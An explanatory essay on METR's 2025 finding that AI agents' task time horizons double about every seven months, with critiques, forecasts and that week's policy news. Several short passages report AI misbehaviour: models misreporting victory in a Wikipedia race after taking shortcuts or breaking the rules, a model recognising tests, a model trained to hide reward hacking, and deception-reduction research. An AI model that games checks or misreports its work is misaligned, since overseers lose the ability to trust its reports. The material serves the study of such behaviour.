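# METR's time-horizon result of March 2025 and Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #108: Straight Line on a Graph"

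## The week of 20 March 2025 and the newsletter that recorded it

On 19 March 2025, the evaluation group METR reported that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with length measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. METR projected in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that if the trend continued, agents would within five years handle a large share of the software work that takes people days or weeks. The next day, Zvi Mowshowitz collected the first reactions in *AI #108: Straight Line on a Graph* (2025), along with the rest of that week's AI news.

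METR (pronounced "meter", short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2022 as a division of the Alignment Research Center, and it became independent in December 2023. Its stated aim is to learn whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, and for most of its history it has pursued this by measuring what agents can do on a computer. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though they give it access to models and substantial free usage. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

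Mowshowitz is a former professional player of the card game *Magic: The Gathering* who later worked at the trading firm Jane Street. In *Bet on it*, an interview on the podcast Complex Systems, he describes his job as "rogue journalist about AI". He usually publishes five posts a week on his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. One is a long roundup of AI news that starts with everyday uses of language models and moves on to regulation and catastrophic risk. In a typical entry, he quotes somebody else's post and then comments on it, in anything from one word to several paragraphs. He warns readers that he trims and tidies quoted text, mostly without marking the changes, and that he writes too fast to check every fact. Quotations taken from the issue are therefore worded as he gave them. The graph was the thirteenth of 23 headings in the contents of number 108. According to the blog's archive,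 number 165 came out on 23 April 2026, so he published 57 issues in the 57 weeks after number 108.

### Rating AI by the length of a task

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that runs the commands in the model's output and returns the results so that the model can choose its next step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the full paper behind the announcement, treats the model and its scaffold together as an AI agent. A score therefore measures the two together, and a better scaffold can raise it without any change to the model.

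Researchers usually track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. A benchmark can compare models only within a limited range of ability. Models below that range all fail, and once models get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer separate a good model from a better one. AI #108 includes a toy example, a tic-tac-toe test on which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet became the first model to make only valid and optimal moves. The test's makers expected OpenAI's o3-mini-high to do the same, but chose not to spend $50 to check. Kwa and colleagues note that serious benchmarks also saturate, and increasingly quickly, which leaves no common measure for models as far apart as GPT-2, from 2019, and o1, from late 2024. They add that the makers of some benchmarks deliberately selected problems that the best models of the day got wrong, which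 biases any comparison with people.

Measuring tasks by how long they take a person gives a scale from seconds to months, which can be extended as long as someone can build and time longer tasks. METR's 50% time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model runs.

Richard Ngo had proposed rating AI systems by task length before METR's graph, in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) works poorly as a yes-or-no threshold and suggested a sliding one, in which a system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t for the task. A 1-second AGI would outperform most experts at quick trivia and at telling whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-hour AGI would do so at exams, short articles and most tasks in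 white-collar jobs, and a 1-month AGI at founding a startup or writing an operating system. A 1-year AGI would do so at "basically everything", since people can almost always split longer projects up. Ngo thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. Part of his reasoning was that longer episodes take a model further from its training data, and that long tasks take more computation and calendar time to practise on.

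A commenter under the post, who had once spent a month or two working out the design of a new kind of lidar, objected that month-long tasks differ in what they demand. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a person a month and might soon be within a model's reach. Developing a set of new concepts for an unfamiliar device also takes a month, but the commenter thought language models would remain unable to do it without new algorithmic breakthroughs. Ngo agreed that models would not master all month-long tasks at once, but maintained that they would master them closer together than one would otherwise expect. The same objection applies to METR's measure, which puts every task of a given length at the same point on the axis. A 50% time horizon is also a far lower standard than t-AGI, because it requires success on half of a set of mostly software tasks, while Ngo's standard requires beating most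 experts at most cognitive work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of around 50 minutes therefore did not make it a "50-minute AGI".

A quantity with a similar name appears in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long report on when AI might transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and for her main family of estimates she used the formula

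$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

where F is the computation the model uses while processing as much data as a person does in a second, P is its number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), and K and α describe how the need for data grows with P. H is the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI, a research group, explains as roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Since H multiplies everything else, a horizon ten times as long means ten times the computation. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and found anything from one second to several years plausible. In Epoch AI's summary, the central estimate moves from about 10^32 arithmetic operations for short horizons to about 10^37 for long ones.

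In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back from 2026, the blog's author credits Cotra with introducing time horizons to the field, and uses METR's measurements to rule out her shortest horizons. I.e., models had long since mastered tasks of a few seconds and AGI had not arrived. That runs together two things that can come apart. Cotra's H describes the feedback a model needs in training, and METR's horizon describes what a finished agent can do. Her own example is a model that handles customer-service calls lasting minutes, though most of what it has to learn shows up within a word or a sentence. (Cotra has since joined METR's staff.)

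### Agents in March 2025

Models at the time beat experts on most exam-style questions but could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR's explanation was that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with any single step.

The journalist Kelsey Piper had just got access to Manus, an agent that browses the web for its user and runs on Anthropic's Claude. "We're close to usable AI browser tools, but we're not there yet," she wrote. Her best guess was that such tools would change how people shop within the following year, though not at their current quality. Mowshowitz had found the same with Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent. He wrote that below a certain reliability, people are better off doing the job themselves. This is relevant to METR's time horizon, which is based on a 50% success rate.

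The other item was a race through Wikipedia, from the article on the Norwegian Sea to the one on karaoke. GPT-4.5 clicked through 47 pages and ran out of time. The model behind Operator accidentally minimised the browser window and could not restore it. OpenAI's o1 came across a link to the karaoke page after restarting the game by mistake, and declared victory without mentioning the shortcut. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started well, then edited the web address instead of following links, and also declared victory. The organisers called it a draw, which Mowshowitz thought fair. He could not tell how far Claude had recognised that it was breaking the rules. An automatic scorer that checked only whether the right page was open at the end would have counted two wins, as would anyone relying on the models' own reports.

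### Policy news

A California working group on AI, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, released its draft report that week. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models, and set up the group instead. The report covered only the risks of frontier models, not the usual wider list of complaints about AI. It favoured disclosure of safety practices, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Mowshowitz had not expected much but found it "actually pretty good" and broadly compatible with the logic of SB 1047.

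The main disagreement Mowshowitz recorded was over who should be subject to such rules. The draft favoured thresholds on models, based mainly on the computation used in training, combined with other metrics it did not specify. Dean Ball, a policy writer who otherwise liked the report, replied that the approach was unworkable if the report's own drafters could not name those metrics, and that lawmakers should set thresholds on companies. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. Mowshowitz had judged the version before the legislature in March worth passing but narrow.

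The comment period for the US government's AI Action Plan had just closed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, opened its submission by saying that it expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction by default. It asked the government to prepare the means to stop AI development later, rather than to stop it now: a national strategy office able to assess capabilities, stronger export controls on chips along with research into verifying agreements, communication channels with China, and limits on the release of dangerous models. Mowshowitz thought this was exactly what MIRI should say to a government that wanted to know how to win a race MIRI thinks would probably kill everyone. His own submission relied on a different argument, that nobody can safely deploy a system they cannot control, so security is a form of capability. The White House published the plan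 in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent of the US AI Safety Institute, had sent the institute's outside partners new instructions. Will Knight of *Wired* reported that the instructions no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Mowshowitz suspected that officials had come to see "AI safety" as another name for the fairness agenda they opposed. He added that the new wording was fine if taken literally, since humans must be alive and in control to flourish. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

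China's government was reportedly tightening its control over DeepSeek, whose R1 model had impressed the field two months earlier by doing so much with little computing power. Employees had been told not to travel and were handing in their passports, provincial officials were screening investors, and the government had told headhunters to keep away. Mowshowitz thought this would put off the engineers who had made the company good. He also expected DeepSeek to grow steadily less willing to publish its methods. The company kept releasing model weights and technical reports through 2025, so his second prediction did not come true quickly.

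### Safety news

Anthropic ties its precautions to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which require tighter security and limits on use for more dangerous models. ASL-3 applies, roughly, once a model gives substantial help with tasks that can do serious damage, such as making a biological weapon. The company warned that its models would reach that level soon, and that testing for it properly required government partners who handle classified information. Mowshowitz remarked that with any exponential one can act too early or too late, and that early warnings look silly. He thought people would soon no longer be able to call this warning much too early. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

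Such tests are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often recognised without being prompted that its situation was artificial, though it sometimes guessed wrong about what the testers were measuring. Given the transcript of a test, it nearly always guessed that the purpose was to evaluate alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. One reader suggested testing for this awareness so that developers could train it away. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo answered that nobody would then know whether the training had removed the behaviour or only hidden it, and that he had no solution. Mowshowitz said more bluntly that suppressing each bad sign as it appears ends badly once the model is the smartest party involved.

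A blind audit at Anthropic was more encouraging. Researchers trained a model to exploit a list of flaws in its reward model, the system that grades answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws that had only been described to it in text and that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Other teams of researchers then had to find out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, one of them within 90 minutes, and the most successful used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces people can interpret. Mowshowitz was more impressed by the speed than by the success, since the teams knew roughly what they were looking for. Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that the task was easier than a realistic audit and said the result did not show that Anthropic could catch everything. His colleague Evan Hubinger reported that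 the same techniques, applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had reproduced a known flaw, an excessive focus on passing tests.

Self-other overlap fine-tuning was the proposal that interested Mowshowitz most. Judd Rosenblatt and his collaborators gave a model pairs of sentences that differed in one word, which referred either to the model itself or to someone else. They trained the model to shrink the distance between its internal activations for the two sentences, on the theory that a model which represents others as it represents itself will be less able to deceive them. They tried this on three open models with 7, 27 and 78 billion parameters. In some cases deceptive answers fell from 100% to about zero, with almost no loss of general performance, and the effect carried over to scenarios not used in training.

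Mowshowitz called the idea "really cool and also highly scary". He objected that the training rewards activations that look alike, and honest behaviour is only one way to produce them. A model could also keep the measured activations close together while its decisions still differ, by encoding the difference in a form the measurement misses. A small model with little training does not learn to do this, so it becomes honest instead. A more capable model under more pressure might well learn it, and the method would then fail just when it mattered. He calls the general mistake the Most Forbidden Technique, which means training against the signal people use to see what a model is thinking. Rosenblatt's results neither confirm nor refute the objection, because it concerns models more capable than the ones he tested. A more modest doubt, raised on the forum LessWrong, was whether the effect would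 carry over to other dealings between models and people, and Mowshowitz thought a further experiment could easily answer it.

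## How METR measured the trend, and what re-analysis found

METR's graph is based on tasks that both people and AI models attempted. The first version of METR's paper, which people read that week, describes 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take a person between one minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each. The other 66, known as SWAA (software atomic actions), are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds. METR added them because GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute, so METR could not use the other two sets to compare those models.

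| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Infer from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write a script that does it |
| 8 hours | Write custom graphics-chip code to make a trading simulation run 30 times faster |

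The human times come from baseliners, skilled people whose attempts at the tasks were timed. METR staff did the SWAA tasks. For the longer tasks, METR paid outside professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who worked in the same computer environment as the agents. The baseliners made over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded.

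A task's human time is normally the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the task counts as an hour long, rather than the 75 minutes an ordinary average would give. METR estimated the time for 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable baseline. On RE-Bench, baseliners had eight hours to score as high as they could, so METR set the human time at eight hours and counted a model as successful if it matched the average score of people who had spent that long.

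METR then ran 13 frontier models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about eight times on each task. (The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent, with 11 models in its summary and six RE-Bench tasks in one of its tables.) Most models used the same basic scaffold, which let them run Python and shell commands. GPT-2 could not take in enough text to use the scaffold, so METR gave it zero on every task outside SWAA, because the much stronger GPT-3 had scored zero on those tasks.

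### From success rates to a time horizon

Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. For each model, METR described this decline with a logistic curve:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here p is the predicted chance that the model completes a task, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half, so a task with t equal to h gets 50% whatever the value of β. METR finds the h and β that best fit each model's successes and failures. Because some tasks are near-copies of one another, such as crosswords of different sizes, METR gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n.

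The same curve gives the time horizon for any other success rate. Alexander Barry's re-analysis for METR (2026), *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, writes the 80% time horizon as

$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, which the paper's abstract rounds to "around 50", and an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes. If the logarithms are natural, β is therefore about 1 (ln 4 / ln(59/15) = 1.01). With β at 1, the model's odds of success are h to t. That gives it a 94% chance of success on a four-minute task (odds of 59 to 4), 33% on a two-hour task (59 to 120), and 11% on an eight-hour task (59 to 480).

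METR fitted a straight line to log h against each model's release date. The slope corresponds to a doubling every 212 days, or about a 3.3-fold increase each year. METR randomly resampled the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and repeated the calculation each time, which gave a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. At an 80% success rate the horizons are much shorter, but they double at almost the same pace, every 213 days.

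METR also read through 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1 to see what had changed. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that did not work, while o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up or submitted too early in 16 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-4. That may only mean that o1 was failing at harder tasks, since it had solved the easier ones.

### The trend on other data

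METR first used only HCAST and RE-Bench, with models from 2023 and later. This gave a doubling time of 191 days, with very wide error bars because there were so few models. Adding the SWAA tasks let METR extend the trend back to 2019, and the longer series gave a similar doubling time. Models from 2024 alone gave 104 days, but METR trusted this faster rate much less because it had only six models from 2024 and early 2025.

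METR found an even shorter doubling time, around 70 days, on a separate benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark consists of real issues from open-source projects, with contractors' estimates of how long each would take an engineer who already knew the code. When METR's baseliners tried four issues from the "under 15 minutes" group, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. For someone new to the code, learning it takes up most of the time on a small fix but little of it on a big one, so the estimates are much too low for easy issues and about right for hard ones. This makes weak models look weaker than they are. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's horizons were 39 and 51 minutes respectively. The SWE-bench trend line is therefore too steep, so METR did not take the 70 days at face value.

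### How realistic the tasks are

METR's tasks are less messy than most work. A program scores them, nobody else is involved, little changes unless the agent changes it, and a single mistake is rarely fatal. To measure the effect, METR listed 16 features of messy work and gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point per feature. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after adjusting for the task's length. But models had improved at similar rates on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks. This is decent evidence about moderately messy work, but little evidence about work in the upper half of the scale, where METR had no tasks.

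No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Nathan Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* (2026) that this should have been METR's headline result if those tasks are the closest to real work. Thomas Kwa, one of the METR paper's main authors, wrote in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), a piece for METR, that AI companies can train on any task that a program can mark. To build a test that doesn't overstate the models' abilities at all, METR would need more realistic tasks than the companies have in their own training sets, and Kwa admits that this is hard.

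Making a task messier does not always lower a model's success rate. In one HCAST task, the agent has to find a fact in a folder of documents. METR scrambled the file names and stopped naming the report that held the answer. Baseliners then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. With the original wording, o1 tended to search for the exact phrase "AR report", which did not match the actual name, so the search failed.

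METR also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on a handful of real issues from its own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these as the people who maintained the code; one fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models did about as well as their horizons predicted based on the contractors' times, but worse than predicted based on the maintainers' times. They failed all of about 30 runs on the issue that was easiest for maintainers, which was adding short comments to ten files. The sample is small, but it suggests that a one-hour horizon means an hour of work for a competent person new to the code, which an employee who knows the code might finish in a few minutes.

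### Too few tasks, and a stiff curve

By late 2025 the best models had horizons of between one and four hours. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the LessWrong writer shash42 pointed out that METR's data had only 14 tasks of that length. The problem was already visible in March, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded almost 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours but never on the six tasks of two to four hours. A logistic curve smooths out this drop. With β at 1, it predicts about 40% for a 90-minute task and 25% for a three-hour one. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspected that Anthropic had avoided training on those because the skill is dangerous. Because the topics were public, a company could also raise its models' horizons considerably by training for a few of them, perhaps unintentionally.

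One of the paper's authors agreed that the small number of tasks was one of the main reasons not to read too much into the graph. METR staff disputed the post's further claim that the logistic curve more or less guarantees an exponential trend. One of them refitted the data with a different curve and still got exponential growth. The explanation offered was that METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time, and that models' raw scores on them rise at a fairly steady rate.

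The choice of curve does affect individual models' horizons. In the re-analysis for METR, Barry altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6, a later model that sometimes failed very short tasks, so that it succeeded at everything under 15 minutes. Its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to account for occasional failures on easy tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% time horizons by up to 100%. METR had also mistakenly included a term in the fitting procedure that made every curve too shallow. Correcting this in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. Barry still considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these, often a factor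 of two in each direction.

### The baseliners

Witkin's harshest criticism is of the human completion times. METR recruited its HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional contacts and got about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, and gave speed bonuses only to the fastest. The baseliners also knew less about each task than someone who does that work for a living. Witkin concludes that the times are too long, possibly by a lot, and that the models therefore look better than they are.

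The comparison with METR's maintainers supports him on expertise. The effect of the pay is less clear, because METR's appendix describes an opposite incentive. Contractors earned most from successful attempts, so they had reason to make a quick guess or give up and move on. Measured the same way as the models, the baseliners had a time horizon of only about an hour and a half, though METR was prepared to pay them for eight hours per task. METR attributes this largely to people giving up early or lacking the right expertise, so it left failed attempts out of the human times. But if some people failed because the task was hard, the recorded times are too short. Kwa, writing for METR, accepts that top engineers would be faster than the baseliners and that choices like these can shift horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, but defends the choices as reasonable and says consistency mattered most.

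The task times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of staff estimates fall within a factor of four.

Witkin was also concerned that models had seen some answers in training. He could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used, and 11 of those had public solutions. Barry tested this by leaving out the public tasks, and most models' 50% time horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench tasks, which Anthropic said it had not trained on. But Barry counts far fewer tasks as public than Witkin does, so the test may have missed some.

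### Why the slope can be right when the levels are wrong

If all of METR's human times were three times too long, every model's horizon would be three times too long as well. On a logarithmic scale, this raises every point by the same amount, log 3, so the slope of the line and the doubling time don't change. Errors from the choice of tasks behave in much the same way. If the hour-long tasks in the set are unusually easy, the horizons of all the models that can attempt them are inflated together. This is why METR was more confident in the slope than in the horizon of any particular model. In its announcement, METR estimated that a tenfold error in the levels would shift any forecast date by about two years.

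An error in the task times changes the slope of the trend only if it grows or shrinks with task length, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, which limits the effect. If the times were right for the shortest tasks and the error grew steadily until the longest tasks were listed at twice their true time, the true range would be a factor of 5,000. That is 92% of the measured range in logarithms, so the doubling time would be 229 days instead of 212. If the longest tasks were listed at five times their true time, it would be about 257 days, just outside METR's interval.

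Witkin thinks an error of this kind is likely. Experts can't do a ten-second task much faster than anybody else, but they might do a ten-hour task in a fraction of the time. In that case, real progress has been slower than the graph suggests. METR's paper describes an error in the opposite direction. Often, more than half of the attempts at the longest tasks failed, so counting only the successes makes those tasks look too short and progress too slow. Kwa passes on a related worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

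ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated the effect of several of these errors by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis could not test whether stronger baseliners had taken on the harder tasks. If they had, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true doubling time would be shorter than estimated. Settling Witkin's point about experts would require new baseliners, not just re-analysis of the existing attempts.

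METR's formula also assumes that equal steps in the logarithm of human time are equal steps in difficulty for an AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 should be as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian, examined this assumption. They replaced the logarithm of human time in the formula with a flexible curve, fitted to the data and shared by all the models. They used METR's later data, on 228 tasks and 26 models.

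The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. This means a model that can do two-minute tasks can do most half-hour tasks about as well, and the jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The new curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line did on all 12 measures. It most changed the estimates for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and moved some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. It made almost no difference for the strongest models.

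Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their method also gives each model an ability score without converting difficulty back into minutes. After rescaling, these scores match METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is an exact match), so the horizons seem to be a good measure of how models compare with one another on these tasks, even where their values in minutes are off. Nguyen and Fithian caution that the relation may bend again for tasks longer than the present ones, and that a straight-line fit would not reveal it.

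## The first arguments over extending the line

In its paper, METR extended the trend to forecast when models would reach a 50% time horizon of one month, which it counted as 167 working hours. Its central estimate, for software tasks only, was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. METR chose a month partly because of what Ngo had said a 1-month AGI could do, and partly because new employees take about that long to become useful, so a model with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job the way an employee does.

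Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own horizon gives a similar date. Going from 59 minutes to 167 hours takes

$$\log_2\frac{167 \times 60}{59} \approx 7.4 \text{ doublings}$$

At 212 days per doubling, the horizon would reach one month 1,570 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release on 24 February 2025, in June 2029. METR's central date is a few months later because its forecast starts from the trend line, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above that line. At 104 days per doubling, the rate for models from 2024 and early 2025, the horizon would reach one month in April 2027.

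By the same arithmetic, a tenfold error in the measured time horizons moves the forecast date by only about two years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. But if each doubling took twice as long, the date would slip by more than four years.

METR's interval is only about two years wide because it reflects noise in the past data. METR said that most of its uncertainty was about whether the results apply to real work and whether the growth rate will change. Companies had recently begun training models specifically to act as agents, which could keep producing gains or could produce a one-time gain. The computation used to train the leading models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and METR was unsure that it could grow by many more factors of ten in five years. But METR also thought AI would probably take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours,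 which would shorten the time needed to reach a one-month horizon.

### Forecasts from the graph

In most of the comments that Mowshowitz collected, people tried to use the line to predict dates. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, started from one-hour tasks and a seven-month doubling time, and calculated that AI would reach day-long tasks in 2027, month-long tasks in 2029 and year-long tasks in 2031. The last two dates follow from these assumptions if a year is 2,000 working hours, but eight-hour tasks would come slightly earlier than he said, at the end of 2026.

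The economist Robin Hanson extended the line to year-long projects and got about eight years, which would be 2033. His date probably differs from Wildeford's because he counted clock hours. A calendar year has 8,760 hours, which is 13.1 doublings from 59 minutes and would take 7.6 years to reach. A working year is 11 doublings away and would take 6.4 years. METR measures human times in hours of work, so Wildeford's date is the better reading of the line.

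Beth Barnes replied to Hanson that the 10% horizon is "maybe something like 16x longer" than the 50% horizon, so by then models would also complete some projects that take people more than a decade. In METR's formula, the 10% horizon is 9^(1/β) times the 50% horizon. With β at about 1, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the factor is 9. A factor of 16 would require a shallower curve, with β at about 0.8. Nine years is still close to a decade, so her point mostly holds, but it relies on the far tail of a curve that METR fitted to tasks of at most 30 hours.

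Barnes also expected that within five years, AI would reliably do any software or research engineering task that takes people days, and many that take far longer. Five years is 8.6 doublings, which would raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes to about 98 hours, or 12 working days. Her forecast follows from the trend line if "reliably" means 80% of the time.

### Reasons to expect faster growth

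Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thought the long-term trend line was probably too slow because companies had only recently learned to get better results from more test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on an answer. He considered the 2024–2025 trend the best guide, but thought progress could be even faster, and predicted that GPT-5 would be above the trend line if it could use a lot of computation. METR's cost figures support him. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an engineer would have charged for the same task, which left room to spend more. Brundage limited his forecast to code. He expected progress in other areas to be rapid too, but a little slower, and he didn't think METR had shown otherwise.

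Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, called the graph probably the most important single piece of evidence about AGI timelines. He expected growth to be superexponential, with each doubling taking perhaps 10% less time than the one before. He and Eli Lifland had made a quick calculation that put AGI in 2028.

If the first doubling takes T days and each one is shorter than the last by a fraction α, then n doublings take

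$$T\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

days. As n grows, this approaches T/α, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With T at 212 days and α at 0.1, the limit is 2,120 days. The table compares this curve with the two constant rates, starting each of them from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| 50% time horizon | 212 days per doubling | 104 days per doubling | 212 days, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|
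| One day (8 hours) | November 2026 | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| One month (167 hours) | June 2029 | April 2027 | April 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | July 2031 | April 2028 | February 2029 |
| Infinite | Never | Never | December 2030 |

If the first doubling takes 212 days, the horizon on Kokotajlo's curve would be between seven and eight working months at the end of 2028. His date for AGI therefore holds only if the first doubling is faster or if a horizon of some months is enough to count as AGI. If the first doubling takes 104 days, the curve reaches infinity at the end of 2027.

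Kokotajlo said that his reasons were theoretical and owed very little to the recent uptick in the data. His group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario *AI 2027* two weeks after the newsletter, and later restated the reasons in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The first reason is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which no exponential reaches in finite time. METR's paper makes the same point in a paragraph on AGI. The second is that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Going from one minute to two may take an unrelated piece of knowledge, but going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly takes more of the same ability to plan and keep a project on course.

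The argument from infinity depends on what counts as success. METR measures how often a model completes a task, not whether it does so more often than people. By that measure, METR's baseliners had a horizon of about an hour and a half, so an AI could match them at every task length without having an infinite horizon. The original *AI 2027* forecast acknowledged this problem. The definition also works poorly for very long tasks, because METR times only the successful attempts. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but that does not mean mathematicians in general can do it in seven years. Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, that does not determine when the line starts to bend.

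The argument from shared skills bears on when the bend comes, but nobody had measured the effect. The AI 2027 forecast guessed that going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9^6 is about 0.53, so the guess agrees with the 10% figure. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal doubted that the guess holds for language models, which learn from examples. An amateur can often get through a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long one takes experience that few people write down.

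titotal, a computational physicist, also showed how little the data could settle. Kokotajlo's type of curve, fitted to METR's 80% time horizons, gave an infinite horizon by 2030. Another superexponential curve with the same number of adjustable parameters fitted about equally well and gave a horizon of a few months. The date of infinity, T/α, doesn't even depend on the starting horizon. When a Reddit user set it to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the forecast's simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely year for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding of a leading company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply. The median did move, to 2035.

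The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and that its published reasoning was underdeveloped. It corrected the errors that titotal and another critic had found and made a few smaller changes. In the version of the model that extends METR's trend, using Lifland's settings, these revisions moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. But the group still thought it should have given superexponential growth a higher probability than its original 45%. The shared-skills argument is a fair reason to take some acceleration seriously, but the 10% figure, which determines the dates, was a guess.

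### Tasks outside coding, and actual jobs

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, was unconvinced that the trend applied outside coding. He said that AIs did not seem able to act as coherent agents for even short sprints at tasks such as editing a video, playing a brand new video game or organising a happy hour. If the trend was general, he expected very abrupt economic effects. Wildeford had a similar reservation, although he called the graph the clearest evidence yet that AGI could arrive this fast. He wrote that models could do some one-hour programming tasks, but not an hour of therapy or of making slides. Programming is also unusually easy to check, which makes it easier to improve models' performance at it.

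METR had no evidence against this. It expected horizons to differ between fields such as law and computational biology, and none of its tasks required a mouse. A lower horizon in another field would only push back the forecast date. A slower growth rate would be more serious, and a graph of software tasks can't rule that out.

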